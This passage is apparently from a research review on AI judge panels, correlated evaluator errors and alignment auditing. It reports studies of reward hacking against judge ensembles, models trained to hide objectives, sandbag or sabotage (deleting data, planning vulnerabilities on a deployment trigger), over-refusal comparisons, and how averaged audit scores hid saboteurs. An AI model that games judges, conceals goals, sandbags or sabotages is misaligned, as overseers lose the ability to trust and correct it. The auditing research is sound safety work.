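An earlier study of far more models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 of them on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. For another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the rates were 42% and 13%. These percentages can't replace ρ in the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

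Shared mistakes distort judging directly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, that judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by

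(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

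Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

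*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. On all seven of its tests with graded scores, the judges agreed more closely with each other than with the reference labels. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would unreliable labels.

### Different developers, similar errors

Choosing judges from different developers slightly reduces the correlation between their errors, but does not make the errors independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this correlation for 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen's figures cover the models' own answers to questions, whereas Kohli's cover judges' verdicts.

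| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.436 | 0.389 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 |

With the figures in the first row, nine judges from one family would count as 2.0 independent judges, and nine from different families as 2.2. This comparison is rough because Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs. The panel's three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing families did not restore independence when the judges shared a prompt.

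How often models share errors can depend more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same developer. In Kim and colleagues' set of 71 models, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2.2 points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 points more often. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose with accuracy among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Replacing weak judges with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to be shared.

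Mixing model families is still useful because a balanced panel can offset judges' preferences for their own family, even if its members share other errors. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open-weight families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a panel balanced across the families.

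Evidence on model families is limited for the newest judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but only Google had more than one. The paper also warns against applying its correlations to larger or differently composed panels.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

The effective number describes the noise in an average score. It can't predict how often a majority vote will be wrong. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is then zero, but the three judges' errors can still fit together in different ways:

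| Arrangement | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12.5% | 50% |
| Always one or three wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Always none or two wrong | 0% | 75% |

Chen proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. That rate limits the accuracy of every method that returns one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, because the returned answer must be wrong when all the models are wrong.

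In a larger test, all 67 models, including GPT-5.5, failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction.

Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, because with many models, at least one is likely to guess right. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each one right when the options were given. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them were marked wrong on the same ten questions. A panel of five AI judges graded the written answers, so some of the ten may be grading errors. A team with labelled examples should therefore count joint failures directly, using tasks in the same format as the real ones.

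### Searching for an answer the judges overrate

Developers also use judges to pick the best of many answers, or train a model to get high scores from the judges. Both methods favour answers that the judges overrate. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses when a panel protects against it.

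If two judges both score an answer 2 points too high, their average is 2 points too high. If one scores it 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low, their average is right. On a graph with one judge's error on each axis, averaging keeps the part of the error along the diagonal where both errors are equal and cancels the part perpendicular to it. A panel can protect against reward hacking only if its judges' errors cancel when their scores are combined.

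Disagreement between the judges measures only the part that averaging removes. In the first case they agree perfectly and the panel is wrong, while in the second they disagree strongly and the panel is right. More generally, suppose each judge's error is a shared part c plus an individual part u, and that all these parts are independent. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/n,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (n − 1)/n,

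where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared part appears only in the first formula.

Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share. If three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may be too generous by 3 points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

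Many AI judges favour whichever of two answers comes first (or second). On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that even a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Asking the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results removes this bias, because the two errors are in opposite directions.

Search makes the remaining error more dangerous. Suppose a team picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the judges are unbiased on average, and their errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its quality by at most

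√(2v · ln K)

on average, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Taking one judge's standard deviation as the unit and K = 32, this gives:

| Panel | Limit on the average overstatement |
|---|---|
| One judge | 2.63 |
| Nine judges, ρ = 0.4 | 1.80 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.4 | 1.67 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.88 |

If the nine correlated judges choose among 1,024 answers instead of 32, their limit rises to 2.54, close to the limit for a single judge choosing among 32.

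### Weighting the judges and certifying the result

Giving some judges more weight doesn't remove a fully shared error. If the weights add up to 1, the panel's error is the shared error c plus a weighted average of the individual errors. The weights affect only that average, and equal weights already minimise it when the individual errors are independent and equally large.

Afrin and Shihab compared the plain mean of judges' scores with five other rules for combining them, including taking the lowest score and using weights based on the judges' correlations. Five reward models (judges trained to give numerical scores) scored 32 answers by a small language model to each of 120 school maths problems. Only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the other rules did so for between 9 and 13.

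No rule was reliably better than the mean, but the test was too small to exclude a difference of a few points. A panel of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The researchers also tried to certify how far a winning answer's score could exceed its quality. Their method estimates the variance of the panel's error by comparing the scores with two outside measures of quality. A single noisy measure isn't enough, because whenever it is too low, all the judges' scores appear too high at once. With two measures whose errors are unrelated, this effect cancels out on average.

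For the maths problems, the two measures were the correctness of the final answer and a separate reward model's score. The variance estimated from 80 pairs of answers was typically 0.017, but with so few pairs, the method had to add about 0.61 to allow for sampling error. The resulting limit was the largest the scoring scale permitted, so the certificate was valid but uninformative.

Afrin and Shihab estimate that bringing the sampling allowance down to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs. Even that might not be enough. For a choice among 32 answers with a 2.5% error probability, putting the exact variance, 0.017, into their tighter formula gives a limit of about 2.9, which is higher than the largest error possible under their assumptions, 2. The formula allows for rare but very large errors, which knowing the variance doesn't rule out.

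### Different aspects or more copies of one judge

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) built panels of aspect verifiers, language models that each approve or reject an answer after checking one aspect of it. (They are not verifiers in the strict sense, since their approvals certify nothing.) The researchers made 20 of them from two inexpensive models by varying the aspect and the method, such as checking step by step or looking for edge cases. For each subject, they kept the combination that did best on practice questions. Another model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the panel returned the one with the most approvals.

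To test whether variety among the judges mattered, each panel was compared with its best single member, queried as many times as the whole panel. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model writing the answers | MMLU-Pro, varied panel | MMLU-Pro, one judge repeated | GPQA, varied panel | GPQA, one judge repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.7 | 66.3 | 42 | 39 |
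| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3 | 71.0 | 49 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.0 | 64.7 | 50 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.0 | 59 | 58 |

The varied panel won seven of the eight comparisons, but the average gain was only 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA. The GPQA test had 100 questions, so each point is one question. The panels could also vary in model and method, so the gain can't be attributed to the aspects alone. Panels that make the same number of queries may not use the same amount of compute, since a step-by-step check produces more text than a yes or no.

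Lifshitz and colleagues compared methods by total queries, counting both the queries used to write answers and those used to judge them. On competition maths, with up to 256 answers per question, the aspect panel reached 69%, while a single reward model and a simple vote among the answers both levelled off at around 61%. With a small budget the panel did worse than either, because judging used up queries that could have produced more answers. The comparison didn't include repeated copies of one judge.

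Counting approvals also makes poor use of specialists. In one example, a verifier assigned to check unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the solution contained no units. If only one of five verifiers can detect a fault, the faulty answer still gets four approvals. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) proposes calling a specialist only for the kinds of cases where tests have shown that it helps.

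In Chen's experiments, which again concern models' own answers, three answers from different models of similar accuracy beat three from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The mixed models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On competition maths, the 2.0-point gain was not statistically significant.

When the models differed in quality, mixing them usually lowered accuracy. Across all 455 possible teams of three from the 15 models, a majority vote on MMLU-Pro was on average 10 points less accurate than the team's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

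A panel may still be cheaper. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a varied panel of smaller models judged better than one large model, for as little as a seventh of the cost.

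## Audit teams and the faults that nobody found

Auditors have to find faults themselves, often without knowing what to look for or whether any exist, whereas a panel of judges scores answers that someone else has chosen. A second audit team may find faults that the first one missed. Comparing the two teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed, although the estimate is too low when the teams tend to miss the same kinds of faults.

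### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams, none of which knew about the objective, to investigate the model.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One prompt made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information that a model has learned to hide only in its replies.

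The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to show it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance of it being the team with the least access. Because there was only one planted objective, the second and third teams to succeed confirmed the first team's finding without adding to it.

### Pooling many investigations

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, but developers can restart an AI agent from the same point as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when such an agent audited the same model, a single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings. This raised the success rate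 to 42%.

If each investigation independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four will find the objective 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten will do so 75% of the time. But the agent that combines the findings also has to recognise the right hypothesis among the wrong ones, so the pooled rate can be much lower. The 42% figure may also be too optimistic, because the researchers used the same model while developing the agents.

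Pooling can also hide evidence that individual investigations found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. They mixed these with two benign versions and had an automated auditor produce about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which versions were which reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

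The evidence against the other two was in the conversations, and the auditor had nearly always flagged it there, but averaging the scores hid it. For example, if ten of 2,000 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 1, the average is 1.045, which is hard to tell from 1. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Even the successful audit missed some evidence. One saboteur, when prompted outside the usual chat format with the words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, but the researcher hadn't tried this. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did, so the experiment doesn't show how well the audit would work on a model that conceals its behaviour.

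### Different tools find different behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

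The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

Another tool gave the investigator access to conversations from Petri, a program that automatically tests a model in many scenarios. This lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, but it helped with some behaviours. The investigator found deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations with Petri, compared with 17 without it. For a behaviour in which the model withholds information that might lead to animals being harmed, the number of successful investigations fell from 60 to 37 with Petri.

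The investigator relied too heavily on what Petri had found. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often. Giving one investigator two sources of evidence can therefore work less well than pooling the findings of two investigators who work separately. If investigations succeeded independently at these rates, two with chat alone would find these two behaviours 73% of the time on average, while one with chat alone and one with Petri would find them 85% of the time. Two with Petri would do about as well on these behaviours, but on the other twelve, Petri lowered the success rate from about 31% to 26%.

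Some behaviours were almost impossible to find without the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and tools for inspecting its internal activity didn't help. But another tool made the model write messages as a user, and the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. A team without that tool could have repeated its audit many times and learned little more.

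The best tools in this test didn't need access to the model's internals, which may seem to conflict with the four teams' result. However, some of these tools require control over the format of the text the model receives, which an ordinary chat service doesn't offer. Access may also matter more for other faults. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set auditors against models that may deliberately do badly on tests. The auditors tried prompting, additional training and probes of the models' internals. Sheshadri and colleagues report that prompting without access to the internals was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

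### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and on their own for comparison. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) published its own results the same day.

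Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests gave very different impressions of how often the models refuse requests. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, far more than o3 did. Both results can be right, because Anthropic looked for needless refusals in high-stakes scenarios, while OpenAI asked difficult factual questions without letting the models search the web. A team with only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which company's models refuse more.

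Anthropic also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and planning attacks when their instructions encouraged cooperation. OpenAI said this finding broadly matched its own research priorities, so here the exchange served mainly as a second check. OpenAI considered Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour more novel, as they went beyond the areas it prioritised internally. OpenAI found that the Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past, which o3 resisted better.

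Even two auditing agents from the same company can disagree. Anthropic's main agent, which worked from a list of scenarios, found that o3 was about as cautious about misuse as Claude Sonnet 4 and more cautious than OpenAI's other models. Another agent, which chose its own approach in 50 investigations of each model, found that o3 was no better than the Claude models.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes that a model's developer might avoid. Anthropic's main testing software used a text format that OpenAI's models weren't built for, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the automatic grader made more errors on Claude's answers than on those of other models. After checking many cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models.

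The exchange doesn't show how many faults both companies missed. To estimate that number, they would have to search for the same kinds of fault and compare their lists.

### How many evaluators are enough?

Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1990s for usability problems, the features of a program or website that confuse its users. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed in 1993 that if each evaluator finds a share λ of the N problems, then n evaluators together find

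N · [1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ].

Across the projects studied, λ, the average share of problems that a single evaluator finds, was about 31%. At that rate, five evaluators together find 84% of the problems, which is the source of a popular rule that five are enough.

The formula assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each evaluator finds 60% of the problems in one half of the list but only 2% of those in the other half. The average is still 31%, but the curve flattens much sooner:

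| Evaluators | Share found, equal difficulty | Share found, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% |

In the last column, doubling the team from five to ten adds only five points. A team that was finding few new problems might conclude that it had found nearly all of them, when it had found little more than half.

Evaluators often report very different lists of problems. In 2001, Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed eleven usability studies. They measured agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both reported by the number at least one reported. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies.

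Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators have different strengths. Two equally skilled evaluators who each find a random 31% of the problems will agree on only 18% of their combined list. Vague criteria also lower agreement, because they lead evaluators to disagree about what counts as a problem.

### Estimating what remains from the overlap

The number of faults that two evaluators both find helps estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

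Suppose evaluator A finds 20 faults, evaluator B finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 faults, or half. If B is just as good at finding the faults that A missed, B's 15 faults are half of the total, so there are about 30. In general, with a and b faults on the two lists and c in common,

estimated total = a · b / c.

Together the evaluators found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, which leaves about five unseen.

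Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose the system has 60 faults, but neither evaluator can see 30 of them. Among the 30 visible ones, A finds 20, B finds 15 and 10 are common, as before. The estimate is still 30, but 35 faults remain undetected instead of five. Independent evaluators would be expected to have only 20 × 15 / 60 = 5 faults in common. The shared blind spot doubles this overlap, which halves the estimate.

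The covariance from Littlewood and Miller's model describes this effect exactly. If A and B find shares pA and pB of N faults, the expected overlap is

N · (pA · pB + Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between their chances of missing each fault. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low and a negative one makes it too high.

The railway-signalling experiment from the earlier discussion of code readers and testers shows how large the error could be. Its two programs contained sixteen planted faults in all. The table shows what a typical pair's overlap would suggest, based on the average miss rates.

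| Pair | Estimated total (true total 16) |
|---|---|
| Two code readers | 13.5 |
| Two testers | 12.5 |
| One of each | 17.0 |

Pairs using the same method underestimate the total, because both people tend to find the easy faults. The mixed pair comes closest, with a slight overestimate. With more specialised evaluators, the overestimate could be large. If A finds only security faults and B finds only factual errors, there is no overlap and the formula yields no estimate.

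### Overlap in software inspections

Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T applied capture–recapture to software inspections in 1992. Several engineers read the same design document separately, and the team used the overlap between the faults they found to decide whether to keep looking for more. In 2000, Lionel Briand, Khaled El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections where they knew the number of faults. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

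They recommended a version called the jackknife, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k inspectors, the estimate is the number of distinct faults found plus (k − 1)/k times the number that only one inspector found. If four inspectors find 25 distinct faults and 12 of these appear on only one list, the estimate is 25 + ¾ × 12 = 34. The jackknife can't account for faults that every inspector is certain to miss, because those faults don't affect the lists.

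The inspectors also have to agree on when two reports describe the same fault. This is harder for a language model's behaviour than for an error on a particular page. In *AuditBench*, one planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The investigator saw descriptions of this but mistook it for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. If a team counts two different faults as one, it overestimates the overlap between inspectors' findings and underestimates how many faults remain undiscovered.

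### Rare failures of language models

A team can run a language model thousands of times, so it can use how often each kind of failure occurs to estimate what it has missed. Suppose it collects 500 failed conversations at random and sorts them into 40 kinds, ten of which occurred only once. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. Here, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 10/500 = 2%.

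That 2% may contain many kinds of failure, and even a rare kind matters if it is catastrophic. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen kinds by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice, which gives 10²/(2 × 5) = 10. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, points out that this estimate is a minimum.

These estimates require random samples from the conditions the team cares about. Red-teamers instead pursue whatever seems promising. Testing each prompt only a few times also hides failures. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass five trials in a row 77% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the early results and the content of the prompts to decide which apparently safe ones to test more.

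*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples under conditions that make failures more common, then estimates how often those failures normally occur. On realistic coding tasks, estimates that only reweighted the sample could be far too low if the sample contained few of the model's usual failures, or far too high if a rare failure happened to appear once.

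The AI audits described above that measured coverage used planted faults rather than overlap. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) offers an example of capture–recapture in AI research, but it concerns documents instead of faults. An AI agent was instructed to use the overlap between several sources to estimate how many distinct documents they contained. In one attempt, the agent named capture–recapture as its method but only scaled up a small sample.

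### Planting faults to measure coverage

A team can measure an evaluator's coverage directly by planting faults, because it then knows what the evaluator should find. Anthropic tested a red-teaming agent this way before relying on it to examine Claude 4, and the agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. If the agent had also found 14 faults that nobody planted, and these were as easy to find as the planted ones, the estimated number of unplanted faults would be 14/0.7 = 20, with six still unfound.

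Ten planted faults are too few for a precise estimate. Finding seven of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for the true detection rate, so the number of natural faults in the example could be anywhere from 15 to 40.

The average also depends on which faults the researchers choose to plant. Another of Anthropic's agents builds tests for a behaviour that researchers specify. Its tests correctly distinguished models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs, but the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* lists self-promotion and deliberate underperformance in research among the difficult ones. The agent would have scored lower on a set with more of these behaviours.

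Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a natural fault may develop more diffusely. The training method alone greatly affected their results. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

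Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Zhou and colleagues designed the faults in SoundnessBench so that attacks would miss them. An auditor who worries about a dishonest supplier may want such a test, but it would understate how well the auditor finds ordinary mistakes.

A team could also plant faults to measure an auditor's detection rate, which must be known before a clean audit can serve as a certificate. If the team plants 59 faults drawn at random from some class and the auditor finds them all, this shows with 95% confidence that the auditor finds at least 95% of faults in that class. But nobody can draw natural faults at random before finding them, so the team still has to argue that the planted faults resemble natural ones.

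## Choosing and arranging an evaluation team

A team that lacks the resources to use every available evaluator has to choose among them. The evaluators with the best individual records may all certify the same claims, so the choice depends on what each would add to the others. It also depends on which claims need a second check and whether a new evaluator would bring a new kind of test.

### Maximum coverage

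Suppose a team has eight claims to certify and enough money for two of these four evaluators, which all cost the same:

- A certifies claims 1 to 5.
- B certifies claims 1 to 4.
- C certifies claims 6 and 7.
- D certifies claims 5, 6 and 8.

A and B have the largest coverage sets, but together they certify only five claims because B adds nothing to A. A and C together certify seven, as do A and D.

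Mathematicians call this the maximum coverage problem. Here the team can compare all six pairs. But there are about ten billion ways to choose ten evaluators from 50, so a larger team would normally use the greedy rule. It starts with the evaluator that certifies the most claims, then repeatedly adds the one that certifies the most claims still open. In the example, it picks A, then C or D, then the other of those two if the budget allows a third evaluator. The number of certified claims rises from five to seven to eight.

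The greedy rule doesn't always find the best team. Suppose one evaluator certifies claims 3 to 7, a second certifies 1 to 4 and a third certifies 5 to 8. The rule picks the first because it certifies five claims, then adds the second for a total of seven. The second and third together would have certified all eight.

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the shortfall is limited. The greedy team always certifies at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best team of the same size would certify. To see why, suppose the best team of k evaluators certifies M claims and the greedy team has certified G so far. The members of the best team together certify at least M − G claims that are still open, so at least one of them would add (M − G)/k or more. The greedy rule picks an evaluator that adds at least as many, which closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k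 picks, the gap is at most

(1 − 1/k)^k · M.

This is a quarter of M for two evaluators and always less than M/e. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better share unless P = NP.

The guarantee assumes that the team knows the coverage sets, which it usually has to estimate from results on similar claims. If each estimate of what an evaluator would add can be wrong by up to δ claims, the greedy rule may pick an evaluator that adds up to 2δ fewer claims than the best choice. The same proof then gives the guarantee with M − 2kδ in place of M. For a team of five with M = 90 and δ = 3, the guaranteed number of claims falls from about 60 to about 40.

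Selection also makes the estimates too optimistic, because the evaluator that looks best may have been lucky on the sample. Whoever picks the team should therefore choose members using one set of claims and measure their joint coverage on another. They also need results for each claim. If they knew only that the four evaluators certify five, four, two and three claims, they would probably hire A and B, even if another pair would cover more claims together.

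When evaluators have different prices, a greedy rule that always picks the one adding the most claims per dollar can choose a team that certifies far fewer claims than the budget allows. With a budget of $10,000, the rule picks a $1,000 evaluator that certifies two claims over a $10,000 evaluator that certifies fifteen, and the remaining $9,000 is too little to hire the second. A simple safeguard is to compare the greedy team with the best single evaluator the budget allows and choose whichever certifies more.

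### Paying for second checks

Some claims are important enough to need a quorum of r separate checks. In the example, claims 1 to 6 each have two possible checkers, but only C can certify claim 7 and only D claim 8. If either of those two claims needs two checks, the team has to find a fifth evaluator, however much money it has for the other four.

The table shows how a fixed budget trades new claims against second checks.

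| Team | Claims with at least one check | Claims with two checks |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 4 |
| A and C | 7 | 0 |
| A and D | 7 | 1 |
| A, C and D | 8 | 2 |
| A, B and D | 7 | 5 |
| All four | 8 | 6 |

A and D cover as many claims as A and C and provide more second checks, so they are the better pair once second checks matter. Replacing D with B loses two claims and gains three second checks. If a second check is worth w times as much as a first, A and D score 7 + w and A and B score 5 + 4w, so A and B are better when w is more than two-thirds. With three evaluators, A, B and D beat A, C and D when w is more than one-third. The threshold is lower for the larger team in this example because it has less left to gain from new claims.

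The greedy rule can handle this too if each claim earns a point for every check it receives, up to r. At each step, the rule picks the evaluator that adds the most points. The 63% guarantee then applies to the point total but doesn't ensure that any particular claim gets all the checks it needs, so the team has to look at the most important claims individually.

### Repeating a test and adding a new one

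A team can also spend its money on repeating the same test. This reduces random error, but it doesn't show how a system behaves in situations the test leaves out.

Suppose a company plans to use a chatbot only for customer complaints, but tests it on equal numbers of complaints and routine questions. The chatbot handles 80% of them well. If the company records only this overall rate, the success rate on complaints could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how well the chatbot did on the routine questions. Testing it on a million more cases in the same proportions would make the overall estimate more precise without narrowing that range.

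Now suppose a second test contains one quarter routine questions and three quarters complaints, and the chatbot handles 70% of them well. Twice the second result minus the first gives the success rate on complaints:

2 × 70% − 80% = 60%.

The two tests together answer a question that neither answers alone. But the calculation magnifies errors, so if each result is off by one percentage point, the answer can be off by three.

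Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, turns this into a general rule. The tests determine a system's reliability in use exactly when the mix of situations it will meet is a weighted combination of the mixes in the tests. (The weights can be negative, as in the example.) Otherwise, two systems can get identical results on every test and still differ in use. Fitas recommends planning an audit in two stages:

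1. Work out how uncertain the answer would be if every existing kind of test had unlimited data. If it would still be too uncertain, add a new kind of test.
2. Once the tests are broad enough, work out how many independent tasks are needed to reduce the random error.

Fitas gives exact figures for systems that generate N answers, score them and return the one with the highest score. Suppose testers know only that a randomly chosen answer is right half the time. The right answers might all be in the top half by score, or all in the bottom half. The highest-scoring of two answers would then be right either 75% or 25% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 almost always or almost never.

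Testing the system with two answers, then three, and so on narrows the range. If the system will choose from 100 answers, testers who know its exact accuracy with every number of answers from one to eight may still have a range 91 points wide. To be sure of a range no wider than ten points, they have to test every number from one to 19. With 400 answers, the upper number rises to 38 under Fitas's formula.

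A more direct test would check the answers the system returns when it chooses from 100, as it will in use. This passes the first stage immediately. For the second, 738 independent tasks are enough for a 95% confidence interval ten points wide.

These figures assume that the answers are independent draws from the same source and that the system always returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. They also assume that an answer with a given score is as likely to be right in use as in testing. An AI agent that changes its approach after each failed attempt doesn't meet these assumptions. The general rule can still apply, but only if the team knows or can estimate how often each situation arises in the tests and in use.

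The 91-point range is also a worst case, in which the chance of being right jumps up and down as the score rises. For a system that chooses from 64 answers and is tested choosing from one to eight, the widest possible range shrinks from 72 points to about two if a higher score never lowers this chance and each percentile of the score raises it by at most one point. The tests can't confirm these assumptions, so the team needs separate evidence for them.

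Fitas illustrated the problem with existing data on 164 programming tasks, each with 100 programs written by a small Llama 3 model. Choosing the program that passed the most AI-written tests gave a correct one 71.5% of the time. Fitas then hid this figure and found that the results for one to eight programs alone were compatible with any success rate from 18.6% to 99.2%. Extending the tests to 20 programs passed the first stage of the audit, because it narrowed the range to 4.7 points if the results were exact. It failed the second stage because allowing for the random error from having only 164 tasks widened the range to 89.7 points.

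Choosing which programs to check made a large difference. Fitas used half of the tasks to pick a sampling rule, then tested it on the other half with 500 checks. When programs were checked at random, the error was at most 18.0 points in 95% of trials. Checking only programs with scores in the top 5% reduced this to 4.9 points, because the system's final choice nearly always comes from that group. The experiment used data that was already labeled, so it doesn't show how much a company would save in a real audit.

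### Blind spots a team can control

The covariance between evaluators is hard to measure, but a team can often see what the evaluators have in common before hiring them. The table lists four cases from earlier sections.

| What the evaluators share | Example | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nine AI judges, probably trained on much of the same text, counted as about two | Add a check that doesn't use a language model, such as running the code |
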